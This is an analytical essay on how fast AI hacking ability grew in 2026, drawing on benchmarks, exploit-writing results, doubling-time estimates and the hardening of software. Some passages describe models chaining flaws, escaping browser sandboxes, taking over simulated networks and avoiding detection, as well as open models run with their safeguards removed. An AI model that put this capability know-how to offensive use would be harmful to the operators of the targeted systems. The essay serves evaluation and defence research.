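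Software that checks exploits automatically can be wrong. XBOW has a separate program confirm each exploit before the company reports it, but for one class of website flaw, GPT-5 occasionally produced results that this program wrongly accepted, so XBOW's engineers had to improve it. A stronger model can create more of this specialised work, at least for a while.

In November 2026, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent Daniel Stenberg's curl team 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one e-mail. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se) reports that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, because following its advice would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

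Therefore, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem in the code, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Ordinary bugs accounted for 80% of these reports, compared with about 43% of those curl received earlier in 2026. Stenberg called the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to claim vulnerabilities.

The same system could do badly in curl's review and still reach the 89% agreement on severity that Anthropic's contractors had reported in April. The contractors mostly saw the model's most severe findings, while 44 of the 45 curl reports were submitted as low severity, close to the line between a vulnerability and a harmless bug. Curl's team had also recently moved that line because it was receiving more reports of far-fetched problems than it could handle.

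The comparison also depends on the kind of flaw. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed by then in 2026, Stenberg attributes only 14 to mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. Most of the others concern what curl is supposed to do, such as which website may receive a cookie. A sanitiser can't settle that, so someone has to decide whether anyone would use curl in the way the bug report describes and whether doing so would harm them.

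Mythos may be better than earlier models at this kind of sorting. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws are that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter, partly because it can check a reported flaw by writing an exploit for it. Companies that tested Mythos also found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which of those flaws to fix first. These advantages save human time, which is often scarcer than computing power.

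The strongest case for small specialised models comes from a related task, matching known vulnerabilities to the type of weakness behind them. IBM's CyberPal 2.0, a family of security-trained models from 2025 with 4 to 20 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and several other general models at this task. It is useful clerical work for a security team, but it does not involve finding a new flaw or judging whether one is real. The general models in the comparison were also old by the end of 2026.

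Harnesses that run the code are thus the best defence against reports of flaws that don't exist, and they work with many models. Human maintainers are still the best judges of whether a real bug is a vulnerability. XBOW's Ciccone (2026), in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, makes much the same case as Leano did for Xint, that businesses need more than another source of findings. Both are describing what their companies sell, but Stenberg has the same problem and isn't selling a solution. He says invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring. Accurate reports of trivial problems have replaced them, and in October the volume led his team to start handling less serious vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help.

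### Exploits

General models have their clearest lead in exploitation. Mythos turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits far more often than Opus 4.6 had, and this worried Anthropic more than the model's skill at finding flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos could turn separate flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack. Epoch AI, which sells no security products, reached a similar conclusion from about fifteen benchmarks. It judged Mythos a major advance in exploitation but was undecided about discovery.

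*ExploitGym* tests this skill on its own. Each task gives an agent a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and the agent has to turn these into a working exploit. The 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI, on 120 (13%). However, some of the flaws can't lead to full control. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% probably can, which would mean Mythos succeeded on about 27% of those.

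AISLE's cheaper models had done less well at this stage. Fort told seven of them which of FreeBSD's usual protections were absent, and all seven correctly explained why the flaw was exploitable and what general type of attack would work. He then described a practical obstacle that Mythos had overcome with an ingenious method. None of the seven thought of that method, and although several proposed alternatives, neither Fort nor the models tested them. Fort suggests that this may be where a model like Mythos has a real advantage, although he expects the gap to narrow if cheaper models get proper tools.

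Extra security training can help a general model further. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that a cyber-tuned version of GPT-5.5 scored above Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer general model, in June 2026. The ordinary GPT-5.5 had trailed the older Mythos Preview on *ExploitGym*, so the tuning may have improved performance by more than the gap between the two companies' models. But the two results come from different tests, and Anthropic could tune its own model similarly.

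OpenAI then combined a cyber-tuned model, GPT-6 Cyber, with an elaborate harness. The model is a variant of the general model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI at first offered it only to selected security customers (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits*, 2026). OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes running it on the Linux kernel. Scout and analyst agents searched for flaws, and later stages checked each one, assessed whether an attacker could use it and wrote a patch. A single run, which cost $1.2 million, validated 948 flaws and generated patches for them.

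All 948 were *local privilege escalation* flaws, which let someone who already has limited access to a machine take full control of it. A stranger on the internet could not get in using these flaws alone. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that the system had identified 1,724 flaws in all, so it exploited 55% of them. It used at least ten previously unknown techniques, which is some evidence against the veteran researcher's prediction to Ptacek that agents would produce only variations on well-documented themes.

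Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw, roughly sixty times the $21 that each of Mayhem's exploits cost. But Mayhem could choose from tens of thousands of mostly obscure programs, while OpenAI's system attacked the Linux kernel, one of the most closely studied pieces of software in the world. An old specialised tool may still be the cheaper way to exploit less secure programs.

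OpenAI's system doesn't clearly support either side, because its model is a general one with extra security work and its harness is about as specialised as any on record. OpenAI also reports that stronger models found more vulnerabilities, so the harness alone doesn't explain the results. The total of 948 exploits doesn't show how many the ordinary GPT-6 Astra would have written in the same harness, or how many GPT-6 Cyber would have written with only a one-paragraph request. But every system near the top in exploitation used one of the newest general models, and no specialised tool without one had come close on targets this hard.

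## How suddenly hacking ability rose

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Opus 4.6 could almost never write an exploit for a modern browser, while Mythos Preview succeeded most of the time, at least under test conditions. If this was a jump above the earlier trend, people had little warning from older models. If it continued an already steep trend, anyone who had measured the right things could have seen it coming, although they may not have had long to act.

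### From two exploits to 181

The best-known comparison uses flaws that Opus 4.6 found in the part of Firefox 147 that runs website code, all of which Mozilla fixed in the next version. According to Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made the exercise into a benchmark, with five attempts at each of 50 types of crash. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts and got partial control in another 29.

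That is a success rate of 72%, against 1% or less for Opus 4.6. However, Opus made its attempts before the benchmark existed, so the two models did not take exactly the same test. The 181 exploits also include repeated successes against the same flaws. The target was a copy of one Firefox component without the browser's sandbox, which confines hostile code, so none of these exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's computer by itself.

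Anthropic also runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, which are places where a program accepts outside data. Anthropic grades the worst crash on five tiers, from a basic crash to full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers and one in the third. Mythos caused 595 in the lowest two tiers and a handful in the next two, and took full control of ten programs.

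A rise from zero to ten has no finite ratio, which is why AI Impacts leaves such cases out when it measures jumps. The count is also small, at ten successes in 7,000 tries. If Opus 4.6 could take control of three programs in every 7,000 on average, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of no successes in a test that size. The true improvement at the top tier may therefore be enormous or only about threefold.

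Results vary widely across other tests of the same two models. Cheng and colleagues compared them on *ExploitGym*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested both on a simulated attack on a company network and described the test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

| What the testers counted | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
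| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 16 | 22 | 1.4 times |
| Minor crashes in OSS-Fuzz projects | About 250–275 | 595 | A little over 2 times |
| *ExploitGym*, control gained through any flaw | 36 | 226 | 6 times |
| *ExploitGym*, control gained through the intended flaw | 15 | 157 | 10 times |
| Working exploits for Firefox 147 | 2 in several hundred | 181 in 250 | At least 70 times |
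| Full control of OSS-Fuzz programs | 0 | 10 | No finite ratio |

The improvement looks larger the more complete the result has to be, as one would expect when success depends on a chain of steps. If a browser exploit took ten steps that all had to succeed, a rise from 1% to 72% overall would need each step's success rate to go from about 63% to 97%. That is a big gain for two months' work, but it is much smaller than the roughly seventyfold rise in the overall rate.

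ExploitBench, a newer benchmark, records the intermediate steps of an exploit. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs website code, and automatically checks which of 16 abilities the model gains from each. Cheng and colleagues report that every model they tested could trigger the flaws. Models from Opus 4.6 onwards also made some progress inside V8's sandbox, but only Mythos could reliably escape it. Mythos gained the highest ability, running arbitrary code, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so in the same harness, though one did twice in a private harness.

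A tester who recorded only complete exploits would have seen none before April and then a sudden jump, but recording the intermediate steps as well would have shown that Opus 4.6 was already partway to one in February. These results are good evidence for a discontinuity in complete exploits, which are what attackers want, but much weaker evidence for a discontinuity in the skills needed to produce them.

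### What models could do in January

Older models were already writing exploits in quantity three months before Mythos appeared, though for an easier target. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes a January 2026 experiment in which Heelan gave agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. One of his Opus 4.5 agents had found the flaw.

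Heelan gave the agents six scenarios with different protections and goals, and they wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most took less than an hour, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest scenario combined several modern protections and took GPT-5.2 just over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, or about $150 counting the other agents running at the same time.

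He cautions that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox, and is at most a tenth as complex. He adds that the exploits relied on known gaps in the protections, as human-written exploits usually do, and that none defeated a protection in a new and general way.

The first warning helps explain the Firefox figures. Opus 4.5 could write exploits for QuickJS, but its successor could write hardly any for Firefox, presumably because Firefox is much harder. The jump from two exploits to 181 therefore shows when Anthropic's models became good enough for Firefox in particular. Similarly, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic broke the speed record for the crossing after years of progress on shorter flights.

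Heelan thought language models could probably handle harder targets already or would do so soon, but he wouldn't say so for certain until somebody had spent the money to find out. He urged the leading laboratories to run their models on Firefox and the Linux kernel with a very large budget and to publish the number of exploits, even if it was zero. Anthropic published its Firefox figures about three months later. That gave anyone who had taken Heelan's results seriously some time to prepare, but not much for a company that takes months to install patches.

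A sudden rise in results can also come from a sudden rise in spending. As Heelan made the tasks harder, he could keep finding solutions by buying more tokens, and he ran out of budget before the models stopped making progress. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos, but also with Anthropic's offer of free use.

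Some companies that tried Mythos early reported a gain in speed. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos and other leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks, which is at least 17 times as fast. This doesn't necessarily mean the models found anything a patient human tester would have missed, and Mozilla had said much the same about the flaws in its own software.

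If Heelan's reading is right, hacking ability rose quickly in calendar time but did not depart much from the trend, so the trend is worth measuring.

### How to estimate a doubling time

AISI expresses the trend as a doubling time, which is how long it takes for the hardest task that models can manage to become twice as long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method, which has three stages:

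1. AISI gives each task in its test suite a length, meaning the time a human expert needs for it. It timed real experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
2. It runs a model on the tasks, with at most 2.5 million tokens for each one, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. This is the model's time horizon.
3. It takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their time horizons.

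With only two models, the calculation would be simple:

doubling time = months between the models ÷ log₂(later time horizon ÷ earlier time horizon)

AISI puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. If another model reached 64 minutes after 9.4 months, the horizon would have doubled twice, so the doubling time would be 4.7 months.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same doubling time for some areas of AI ability. By February 2026 AISI's estimate for cyber tasks had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the first rate, the time horizon would grow 2.8-fold in one year and eightfold in two. At the second, it would grow nearly sixfold in one year and about 34-fold in two. Because the estimate fell by two-fifths in three months, it is a poor guide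 to progress two years ahead.

The newer figure doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lyptus Research tested models against ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. For software engineering, AISI calculates from METR's data that the time horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months if Mythos is included. The recent doubling time is therefore four to six months on all three sets of tasks, and both hacking estimates show progress speeding up.

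Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI does not know whether they were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Its tests also could not measure how far ahead they were, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve hours. Mythos completed all six on every attempt, so a model that could handle week-long tasks would have got the same marks. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt.

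The same result also looks like a smaller jump when it is measured against a faster trend. Suppose a new model has four times the time horizon that forecasters expected, which puts it two doublings ahead. Two doublings take 16 months at AISI's November rate but only 9.4 months at its February rate.

A doubling time for one kind of measurement does not apply to another. Anthropic tests its models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and adds up how much money they could steal in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues found that this sum had been doubling every 1.1 months, and every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. At the second rate, it would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year, which can't continue for long because the contracts hold a limited amount of money. The totals also depend on a few large thefts. Mythos took $35 million, about 75% more than the next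 model, from 12 contracts.

Short doubling times are evidence for a takeoff that is fast in calendar time, at least within hacking. Ability can double quickly without a sudden jump, and AISI's original trend was a smooth curve.

### Seven months ahead

Epoch AI has the most useful estimate of the size of the April jump. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a cyber version of its Capabilities Index. Scores on it had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

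Seven months is more than most estimates of Fable 5.2's jump on the general index. Even the top of the range is far below AI Impacts' ten-year standard, though this trend, too, is very young to be judged by it. For defenders, this means that abilities expected in about November arrived in April.

Much of the seven months comes from large gains on four tests: *ExploitGym*, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and the smart contracts. Several older benchmarks were useless for the comparison because the best models already scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI could see the gap clearly only because researchers had just published harder benchmarks. A jump in April 2025 might have gone unrecorded because there was no suitable test, so 2026 may look unusual partly because measurement had improved.

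Release dates can also make progress look more sudden than it was. Mythos Preview had at least two versions, an early internal one and the stronger one that Anthropic's partners received. Epoch AI found the early version very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking. AISI tested both versions on The Last Ones, the simulated company network in the earlier table. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. The early version was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and the later one succeeded in six.

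AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, imitates an organisation with industrial machinery. The early version of the model never completed it, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the machinery. The later version completed it in three of ten attempts.

With only ten attempts, the difference between three and six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the model really improved between versions. Anthropic's staff could therefore have seen the rise in stages, while the public saw a single jump on the day of the announcement. AISI warns that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what AI can do, so a forecaster who plots only released models will see larger jumps than actually occurred.

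Neither network was a hard target. Each attack began with the model already inside the network, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. But AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens and expects that Mythos would have done better with more.

### One upgrade, many measures

Outside testers tried both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks, so OpenAI's move from one to the other also tests how much the choice of measure matters. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, the hardest network AISI had built. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that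 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

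In January, Heelan explained why the absence of defenders matters. An exploit writer can fail repeatedly on a private copy of the target and then use the version that works. An intruder has to do some of the searching inside the live network, where one wrong move can get the operation noticed and thrown out. He thought his own results showed less about intrusion than about exploit writing. Zero Energy is an intrusion task with no defenders to notice a wrong move, so the models' perfect record shows that they can find a route through a well-secured network, but not that they can do so unnoticed.

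Irregular, which tests AI models for dangerous hacking skills, compared Sol and GPT-6 Astra on three other sets of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the hardest set, FrontierCyber, as 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage attacks, and the "atomic" challenges are short tasks that each test one skill.

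| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

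Someone could use this table to argue that hacking ability went from nothing to perfection, that it roughly doubled, or that it hardly changed. Sol already found the short tasks so easy that the new model had little room to improve, except at avoiding detection, where it was no better. The elite tasks were too hard to show any improvement, and both models may be far from solving one or very close.

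The middle rows are the most informative, although Irregular's labels are only predictions of difficulty. Sol did slightly better on the "hard" challenges than on the "easy" ones, so the labels were a poor guide to what that model found difficult. The overall count doesn't depend on the labels. Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges and Astra solved 86, about two and a half times as many. That is a large improvement for one upgrade, but far smaller than the change from never to always on Zero Energy.

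Pass rates can also hide progress. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every attempt at Zero Energy, but Constantin reports that a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore attempt about two and a half times as many networks.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, less than five months after Anthropic announced a model that could fully exploit about half of the same flaws. Because the flaws were already public, OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen them during training. It therefore built its own version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and Astra scored 39% on these, according to noze.it's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*

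The 61-point gap may overstate how much Astra had memorised, because the newer flaws might be harder to exploit and V8's defences might have improved. Still, 39% is the better guide to how well Astra can exploit a known flaw that it probably didn't see in training. OpenAI says that Sol did much worse on the same 20 flaws while using far more tokens, so there was a real improvement. Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

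Astra scored 42.4% on *ExploitGym*, according to noze.it. Opus 4.6 had scored about 2% and Mythos about 17%, so the best of these scores rose by around 8 points a month from February to April and around 5 points a month from April to September. If OpenAI ran the test under similar conditions, progress slowed after April rather than accelerating. It was still very fast over the summer.

Testers also reached different conclusions about the hardest attacks. OpenAI rated Astra its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, partly because in tests led by its experts Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. AISI said its results supported that rating. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The three used different targets, and "hardened" has no agreed meaning,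 so these findings may conflict less than they seem to.

The people in charge of these tests were surprised. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, written in August, says that after evaluations "over the past few days", the company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out critical cyber capability. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as having expected Zero Energy to last much longer. The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

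Their surprise does not prove a discontinuity. AISI tested no model between Sol and Astra on Zero Energy, so nobody knows whether an intermediate model would have shown a gradual rise in success. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks that models can handle roughly doubles in the five months it took to build the network, and a pass-or-fail test can go from impossible to easy in that time. The Zero Energy result is better evidence that progress is smooth but too fast for institutions to keep up with, because AISI meant the test to last and the first new models to take it passed every time.

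### How long the lead lasted

A fast takeoff in which one project leaves the rest behind requires a lasting lead. Anthropic's lead in hacking was short by most measures. On 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the attack on the simulated company network.

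AISI had so far published results only for the early version of Mythos. The later version succeeded six times on The Last Ones, compared with three for GPT-5.5, which never completed Cooling Tower. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the later Mythos was about four months of ordinary progress ahead of GPT-5.5, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. In June, OpenAI's cyber-tuned version of GPT-5.5 beat the newer Mythos 5 on one benchmark. Depending on the measure, Anthropic's lead lasted between three weeks and a few months.

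The near-tie also suggests that hacking ability rose because of general improvements that all the leading laboratories are making. OpenAI could hardly have read Anthropic's announcement, copied the method and trained a new leading model in 23 days, so the two companies must have been approaching the same level separately. If the rise had come from a discovery unique to Anthropic, OpenAI would have been much further behind. According to The Decoder, AISI also attributes the rise to general improvements.

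This makes the spring of 2026 a poor example of one project getting ahead of the others, but it doesn't rule out a discontinuity. Both companies could have made a similar leap at about the same time, perhaps because both started using much more computing power. Both models are above the trend on Epoch AI's index, and AISI calls their gains some of the largest it has seen since it began testing.

The lead over models that anyone can download lasts longer. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best such model was the Chinese GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and about as well on simulated networks as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months,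 a gap of four to seven months means the leading closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

Models that trail the leaders can be very cheap to run. AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its networks cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far on The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. He could also run it on his own computers and remove its safeguards, and DeepSeek would have no way to stop him.

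If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, downloadable models would have reached its level between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that the gap it measured doesn't predict whether open models will keep up with jumps as large as those of April. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. On either estimate, defenders with early access to Mythos had only months to use it before attackers had something as good.

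## Whether earlier tools leave fewer flaws for a stronger system

A new AI system could do less damage if people had already used its predecessors to find and repair the flaws it would look for. One forum commenter, who thought Yudkowsky had overlooked this, wrote: "GPTx is trying to hack GPTx-1 at best." GPTx stands for any generation of model and GPTx-1 for the one before it. The commenter expected people to check important software repeatedly with every capable AI, so each new model would face well-checked code unless takeoff was very sudden. In steps:

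1. Each generation of tools finds the flaws within its reach.
2. Defenders use each generation before attackers do, or at least at the same time.
3. Somebody fixes the flaws that defenders find.
4. Therefore the next system faces software that a system nearly as good has already checked.

Christiano's premises establish at most that the earlier systems will exist. This argument also needs people to make good use of them. If the new system can find everything the old one could and more, then:

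flaws left for the new system = flaws within its reach − flaws that defenders found with the old system and fixed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old system could find 600 flaws in some collection of software and the new one can find those and 100 more. If defenders find all 600 and fix 90% of them, the new system has 160 left to find. If they find all 600 but fix only 12%, it has 628. If they find only half of the 600 and fix 90% of those, it has 430. The new system is only slightly better than the old one, so how much it finds depends mostly on what defenders did beforehand.

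### Sparse or dense

Fixing eight serious flaws helps a great deal if a program has ten, but very little if it has ten thousand. Security writers have long disagreed about which is more typical. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) quotes Dan Geer, who believed flaws were scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them. Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly spread, so that removing the easy ones greatly improves security.

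Spring argues that there are always more flaws to find in any modern software that people use. He therefore recommends spending less on trying to find every flaw and more on distributing patches quickly and building systems that can survive a break-in.

His main argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing. It implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether that program has some interesting property, such as never revealing a password. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a tool that lists every flaw in every program, but it doesn't show that each program has an endless supply of flaws. The theorem still allows proofs about individual programs, and a mathematician can sometimes prove that a short program has no flaws.

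Spring argues more convincingly that whether a behaviour is a vulnerability depends on what the owner wants. A server that looks up internet addresses for any stranger is working correctly if its owner runs a public service, but it has a vulnerability if the owner meant it to serve only one company. Searching the code alone can't settle which the owner intended, so a program has no fixed number of flaws.

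Experience with curl fits Schneier's view better than either extreme. People kept finding vulnerabilities after two leading AI systems had nothing more to report, but nearly all were minor.

### The rising price of the next flaw

The best evidence for the hardening argument comes from fuzzers. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of computing time on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time. But finding each additional flaw within a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two.

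This happens because some flaws are much harder to trigger than others. Suppose one random input in a thousand triggers a program's first flaw, one in ten thousand triggers the second, one in a hundred thousand the third, and so on. Each new flaw then takes about ten times as many inputs as the last. Finding the old flaws again is much easier, since a fuzzer that runs ten times as fast finds them all in a tenth of the time.

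Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month and has stopped finding anything. It moves to 2.5 million machines, finds five critical flaws in the next month, and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find five more in a month, and might not find even that many. Böhme and Falk calculated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the times in their recorded runs, and they ignored the cost of coordinating the machines, so real attackers would do worse. This result strongly supports the hardening argument.

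However, the result assumes that both sides use the same fuzzer. A different search method has different chances of finding each flaw. A model that can read the code may fairly easily find an input that a fuzzer would generate only once in a trillion tries. Mythos found the old FFmpeg flaw after years of fuzzing had missed it.

Something similar can happen with a single fuzzer. When Böhme and Falk ran AFL on the library libxml2, code coverage began to rise faster after a long slow period. They kept the run going for three months and found two phases, each with its own steady rate. Presumably the fuzzer had got into a part of the program it couldn't reach before.

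*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the slowdown with a power law. In its simplest form:

discovery rate after time *t* = *C* × *t*^(−α)

*C* sets the initial rate of discovery, and α measures how quickly that rate falls. In experiments, α was between 2 and 4 for a simple fuzzer that had no information about the program's internals. It was about 0.4 for the outsiders, taken as a group, who reported flaws to a bug bounty programme for payment. After 100 months, the rate is a millionth of what it was after one month if α is 3, but still about 16% of it if α is 0.4.

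The total number of discoveries approaches a limit if α is greater than 1 and keeps growing if α is less than 1. A real program has a limited amount of code, so the formula for continued growth must eventually fail, but that could take many years. The group of bounty hunters probably did so well because its members searched in different ways and each newcomer partly restarted the search.

A new model can do the same. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos as it had in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This is close to a direct test of the forum argument, because a model one generation older had recently checked much of the same code. Part of the increase may have come from Mozilla's better harness and extra searching, but the previous model had clearly left many flaws in Firefox.

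### When searchers find the same flaw

Defenders take flaws away from an attacker only if they find the same ones the attacker would have found. RAND, an American research institute, studied this overlap using a private collection of zero-days from 2002 to 2016. CyberScoop reports that outsiders had independently discovered 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The zero-days stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average.

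For those years, the first premise looks weak, because other people's searches removed only about one in eighteen of the collection's flaws in a year. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and may have been unusual. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, add that the rate depends heavily on the length of time examined.

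AI tools seem to have made bug reports, including duplicates, more frequent. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, as saying that the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day by April 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Most of the recent reports were correct. There were also daily cases of two people reporting the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

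A few weeks later Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* also quotes new kernel documentation, which warns that several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. According to Tom's Hardware, Torvalds concluded that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

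This supports the hardening argument, at least for flaws that popular models find easily. If ten researchers can find a flaw in the same week, an attacker probably can't keep it to himself for seven years. RAND's rates may still apply to flaws that current models can't find, which a stronger system would be able to find.

### Three models and 121 issues

The security company Echo got a very different result in November 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 the same harness, the same code and the same checking process. The targets were three widely used open-source projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms, unreachable problems and documented behaviour, 121 distinct potential issues remained:

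| Number of models that found the issue | Issues |
|---|---|
| One | 100 |
| Two | 20 |
| All three | 1 |

Each model found about 48 issues on average, and any other model found only about 8 of those. A defender who fixed everything one model reported would therefore have left about 40 issues for an attacker with a different model to find. The defender could afford to run all three models, since the whole search cost about $355, but would still have missed some issues.

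Ecologists have a way to estimate how much such a search has missed. If most species in a survey turn up in only one trap, there are probably many more that turned up in none. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this way of thinking to fuzzing, with bugs in place of species. A standard ecological estimate called Chao2 takes this form when there are three searches:

issues that nobody found = (issues found once)² ÷ (3 × issues found twice)

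For Echo's test, the estimated number of missed issues is 100² ÷ (3 × 20), or about 167. Adding the 121 known issues gives a total of about 288, so the three models together probably missed 58%.

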